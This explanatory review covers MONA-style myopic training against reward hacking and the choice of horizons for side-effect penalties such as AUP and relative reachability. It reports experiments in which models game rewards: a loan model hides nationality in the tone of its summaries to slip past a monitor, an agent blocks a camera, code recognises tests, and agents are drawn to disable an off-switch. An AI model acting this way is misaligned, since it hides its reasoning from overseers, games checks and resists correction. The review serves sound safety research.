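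In the second experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the accuracy of the model trained with MONA did not change.

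The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon directly. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

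The experiments show that removing later rewards from training can prevent a hack that agents learn under ordinary training. They don't show how well this works over long tasks, because both language-model environments have only two steps and the environment with more steps is a small grid.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could base approval on what happens after an action, which would reveal delayed effects that are hard to predict. But this can bring back multi-step hacking. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried a version in which a second model, which they did not train further, made the decision from the first model's summary, and the first model received approval according to how good that decision was. Although training still covered only one step, the first model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which influenced the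 second model's decisions.

Protecting against the agent's plans therefore conflicts with learning from experience about late harm. Rewarding observed outcomes gives the agent a reason to manipulate them, but an overseer who uses only predictions may miss a failure that nobody expected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers predict how useful an action will be without observing what follows, and they expect that this will often be the right compromise.

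MONA also limits performance, because an agent can't learn a brilliant strategy from approval if the overseer doesn't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought looked like a mistake. In early 2025 they presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

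MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming environment, for instance, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough for overseers to judge accurately. MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue long plans, since the model could have learned to do so before this training began.

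Outside a simulation, developers would probably have to train a model to give the approval. Heath (2026) tried this in the gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first used the original study's released data to confirm that hacking occurred in 91.5 per cent of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. He then replaced the accurate approval with two classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward.

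In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. Most configurations had only one run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

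## Choosing the horizon of a side-effect penalty

Designers who shorten the horizon for the task reward may still want a long one for harm. With a side-effect penalty such as AUP, three settings affect how late a harm can appear and still count:

- The task discount sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards and penalties when it chooses an action.
- The auxiliary discount sets how much weight each auxiliary value gives to later steps.
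- The length or discount of the inaction rollouts sets how long after an action the comparison with doing nothing continues.

These settings can't replace one another. The delivery robot with a repair kit could mend the damaged cable before it fails at step 20, but has no reason to. A one-step comparison gives a penalty of zero, whatever the auxiliary discount. A comparison after 9 steps also gives zero, but one after 20 steps shows the loss of the whole auxiliary value. If the rollouts are discounted sums, the penalty is 82 per cent of that value with a rollout discount of 0.99 and 12 per cent with 0.9.

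The task discount can also work in the opposite direction, making a more short-sighted agent do less damage. With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty when it acts, but the task reward may come much later. Suppose driving over the cable incurs a penalty of 0.5 now and is the only way to earn a delivery reward of 1 after 50 steps. That reward counts as 0.61 at a task discount of 0.99 and 0.36 at 0.98, so the robot makes the delivery at 0.99 and gives it up at 0.98.

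Researchers have tended to link two of the settings. Turner and colleagues used the same discount factor for the task and the auxiliary values, and set the rollout length separately. Krakovna and colleagues used a separate discount factor for the auxiliary values but weighted the rollouts by the task discount.

### Varying the discount factor and the strength of AUP

Turner and colleagues tested how the discount factor γ, the penalty strength λ and the number of auxiliary rewards affect Model-free AUP, the version with a one-step comparison. The defaults were the same as in their comparison of penalties (γ = 0.996, λ = 0.67 and 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1). The agent stored a separate Q-value for each state-action pair and trained for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each. It moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes and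 then mostly followed its current best policy.

With a low γ, the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving, because its auxiliary values depended heavily on its immediate surroundings. For example, if the agent receives an auxiliary reward only on one distant square, each step away from that square multiplies the auxiliary value by γ, so the scaled penalty is 1 − γ. Over n steps, the penalties add up to λ(1 − γⁿ) after discounting. The final move into the goal is then worth (1 − λ)γⁿ, so the walk is worthwhile only if γⁿ is greater than λ.

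| γ | Scaled penalty for one step | Most steps the agent will take before the final move, with λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 39 |
| 0.996 | 0.004 | 99 |

The experiment's random rewards were spread over nearly every square, so the real penalties for moving were probably smaller, but as γ rises they should shrink in much the same way. The scaled penalty for permanently losing a quarter of every auxiliary value stays at 0.25 whatever γ is. That equals the penalty for two or three steps at γ = 0.9 and for about 60 steps at γ = 0.996, so a high γ makes it much easier to distinguish lasting damage from ordinary movement.

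On Options, the world in which the agent can push a crate into a corner, performance was best at a γ of about 0.996 and declined as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute the decline to sample complexity, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. If a Q-value starts at zero, reducing its error to a tenth of its initial value can take 575 updates at γ = 0.996 and 2,302 at 0.999. The agent had at most 120,000 transitions, spread across all its states and actions. The higher discount factor on the task reward is unlikely to be the cause, since it makes the longer, safe route to the goal more attractive.

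Low values of λ led to side effects on Options. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. This procedure would fail on Correction, the off-switch world, because the agent left the switch alone only when λ was too high for it to finish its task.

No discount factor in the sweep solved Correction either. By the paper's figures, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is (1 − γ)/γ. Multiplied by λ, this penalty exceeds the gain of 1 − λ from reaching the goal only if γ is below λ. But in the simple case above, an agent with γ below λ would not take even one step before the final move, so a discount factor low enough to protect the switch would also keep the agent from doing anything useful.

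The sweep changed the task and auxiliary discounts together, so we can't tell which role of γ produced each result. It also provides little evidence about how late a harm can appear and still be penalized. The best value on Options corresponds to an effective horizon of 250 steps, more than 12 times the length of the longest episode, so it can't reflect how long effects took to appear in that world. And because Model-free AUP uses no rollouts, the sweep did not vary rollout length, the setting that matters most for harm the agent could still prevent.

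### Whether reversible changes should count

The auxiliary discount also determines how the penalty treats damage that the agent could undo. In relative reachability, a state that takes N steps to reach has a reachability of γᵣ^N, where γᵣ is the auxiliary discount. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and one 1,000 steps away has 0.00004. A discount below 1 therefore penalises even reversible changes, and more heavily if they take longer to undo. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to the state, so the penalty applies only to irreversible changes.

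Krakovna and colleagues compared γᵣ = 0.99 with γᵣ = 1 in their gridworlds. These are the results for relative reachability with the inaction baseline:

| World | Decreases only, γᵣ = 0.99 | Decreases only, γᵣ = 1 | Any change, γᵣ = 0.99 | Any change, γᵣ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (leave the dish on the belt) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vase (rescue it and don't put it back) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
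| Box (don't push it into a corner) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Off-switch (leave it alone) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Discounting changed the outcome only in the vase test, and only when the penalty counted decreases alone, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible. With the stepwise baseline, all versions passed this test. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline.

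More generally, the undiscounted version avoids offsetting in a deterministic world because an agent can't lower the penalty by reversing its own work. If the agent can regain access to a state by undoing something, it could already reach that state, so the penalty never counted the state as lost.

With an inaction baseline, the penalty covers delayed effects without rollouts. If the robot can mend the cable only before it fails, the penalty starts when the cable fails, so a robot that plans far enough ahead will mend it in time. But if the robot can mend the cable at any time, the undiscounted penalty stays at zero because repair remains possible, even if the robot never mends it and people are left with a broken cable.

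### The chance that another task begins

The sweep and the reachability tests compare values of γ but don't show what the horizon should represent. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do a different task in the same environment. They interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ, it ends and an unknown task begins from the same state.

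Each possible future task is to reach a particular goal state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. In state s, the agent receives an extra reward of

β · D(s) · average over goals i of γ^Nᵢ(s),

where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal i, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. (In a random world, the formula uses the expected value of γ^Nᵢ(s).)

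Designers can estimate this γ from how the agent will be used. If the robot gets a new task every 100 steps on average, γ is 0.99, and the chance that its current task is still running when the cable fails at step 20 is 82 per cent. This chance equals the weight that the failure gets in a discounted rollout. For a cable that fails after 1,000 steps, the chance is practically zero if tasks average 100 steps and 14 per cent if they average 500.

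A harm that appears after the current task ends counts only if it makes the next task harder. The formula assumes the agent will pursue the next task optimally from its first step, so it gives no weight to damage the agent could repair in time. It also includes only one future task, so it does not count the damage if the cable fails after that task is complete or during an idle night between the two tasks.

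Without a baseline, this extra reward would encourage the agent to take food away from a person, since the person eating it would make some future tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents pursue the same future task, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have reached the goal. If it needs 5 steps and the reference agent needs 12, the reward is γ¹², so the real agent gains nothing by improving on the default. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove that the agent has no reason to interfere. The comparison is harder when events are random. If a person has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase, it has to use what the person would have done on this particular occasion, and they leave open how to compute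 that outside a simulation.

The reference agent starts at the beginning of the task so that the real agent has an incentive to prevent delayed effects of its earlier actions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to go back and close it. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never left the house, closing the door avoids a penalty. This brings back the risk that the agent undoes useful work, which Krakovna and colleagues would prevent by continuing the task reward for as long as the result lasts.

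In their experiments, an agent with exact values and γ = 0.99 caused no side effects or interference in any of the four worlds small enough for the calculation. An agent using a neural network approximation with γ = 0.95 was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, it caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. None of the worlds contained a delayed side effect, so the argument about the door remains untested.

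### The time until someone corrects the objective

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proposes a different meaning for the horizon, the expected number of steps before a person tells the agent its correct objective. Until then, the agent knows only how likely each possible objective is. On each step, the person reveals the correct one with probability p, and the agent then pursues it optimally. The paper calls this a delayed specification game. If designers expect to correct the agent after about 100 steps, p is 0.01.

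Before the correction, the agent should act as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄(s) is the reward in s averaged over the possible objectives, and V̄(s) is the average return the agent could earn from s if it learned the correct objective there. Dividing by 1 − p and comparing with a policy of doing nothing gives an equivalent formula that looks more like a side-effect penalty:

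R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · [ V̄(state after doing nothing) − V̄(s) ].

The penalty strength and the discount factor now both follow from the expected time until correction. The auxiliary values keep the original γ, because the agent will still care about the distant future after the correction. With γ = 0.996, the formula gives these settings:

| Expected steps until correction | Discount before correction | Effective horizon before correction | Penalty strength |
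|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.896 | 10 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.986 | 72 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 200 | 0.001 |

The penalty strength, p/(1 − p), approaches 0 as p approaches 0, so AUP becomes less conservative when the correction is expected later. Turner and colleagues write that the strength goes to infinity, and infer that AUP becomes more conservative. The formula's result fits their own remark that if the correction is postponed indefinitely, the agent can do no better than maximise R̄.

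AUP misses damage that the agent could repair but won't. Attainable values are the right measure in a delayed specification game, though, because the agent will mend the cable if it learns in time that people want it to work. If the cable fails beyond repair before the correction, V̄ drops and the agent loses reward on every step from then on. The agent can foresee this loss through ordinary planning, without rollouts, because the reward depends on the state at each step.

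All of this assumes that the agent can't influence when the correction comes. The formula also treats a higher V̄ as a gain, whereas AUP penalises increases too. In the off-switch world, the formula would reward the agent for disabling the switch, because an agent that is shut down can't achieve anything. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximise its ability to pursue objectives, since the agent might prevent people from correcting it.

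One experiment compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty in two gridworlds, using 1,000 random objectives and replacing the objective after 10 steps. AUP scored higher for 78 per cent of the objectives on Options, but only 49 per cent on Damage, where the side effect is bumping into a person. Both side effects happen immediately, and the agent used fixed settings, including γ = 0.996, instead of ones derived from the time of correction. The experiment therefore supports the idea of judging an agent by how well it does after a correction, but it doesn't test the formula for choosing a horizon.

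In both proposals, the penalty depends on what the agent itself could do later. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead bases the extra reward on the returns that others can expect after the agent has finished. These others follow fixed policies, so the estimate can reflect what they will do about any damage. If nobody is going to mend the cable, the robot loses reward for leaving it damaged, even though it could have repaired the cable itself. This works only if designers have a good estimate of the others' future returns. Because the agent receives the extra reward or loss only when it finishes, it may also have a reason never to finish. The paper proves that an optimal agent will still finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is always possible.

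### Adjusting the penalty during use

Designers usually set a penalty's strength in advance. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the agent's reward on each step is the outcome minus β times the harm rate relative to a reference action, where β expresses risk aversion. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the strength while the agent is working. They also replace AUP's auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, simple safety checks or Q-values.

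The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a safe default. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

utility − λ · penalty.

After each action, someone observes a loss between 0 and 1, and the method changes λ by η · (loss − α), where α is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset a single loss of 1.

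Overman and Bayati prove that over T actions, the total loss is at most

αT + (λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1,

where λ₀ is the starting strength and λ_safe is a strength at which the agent always chooses the default. If λ₀ = 0 and λ_safe = 2, the limit for 10,000 actions is 521, or 5.2 per cent. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires that the default never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the default.

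The guarantee extends to losses that people discover late. If they discover every loss within D steps, the limit rises by D. With D = 500, the limit in the example almost doubles, to 1,021. The extra losses can occur because λ doesn't respond until people discover the first damage, and by then the robot may have driven over many more cables.

Someone also has to trace each late loss to the action that caused it. If the cable fails while the robot is standing still and the evaluator records the loss for that step, the default appears to have caused harm, which violates an assumption of the proof.

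If the overseers foresee that the cable will fail, they can score the action very differently from the default, and a moderate λ will deter the robot before the damage occurs. If the scores differ by only 0.01, deterring an action with a utility advantage of 1 takes a λ of 100, which would also rule out many harmless actions for which the scores differ more. In the off-switch example, the scaled one-step penalty was 0.004, so λ would have to be about 250. If the scores don't differ at all, no λ will deter the action.

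Overman and Bayati tested the method on text-based adventure games in which people had labelled unethical actions. In one game, targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent led to violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent over 100 steps, compared with 21.5 per cent without a penalty. The method also stayed close to its targets on programming tasks. In both experiments, the method received the loss right after each choice, so neither tested the extension to delayed losses.

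The authors describe the method as less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. A permanent harm that happens once in 10,000 actions would be far below a target of 5 per cent. Designers must also decide how long to keep checking for damage. If a cable fails after evaluators have stopped checking, the method counts the robot's crossing as harmless and lowers λ, which makes the robot less cautious with each cable it damages.
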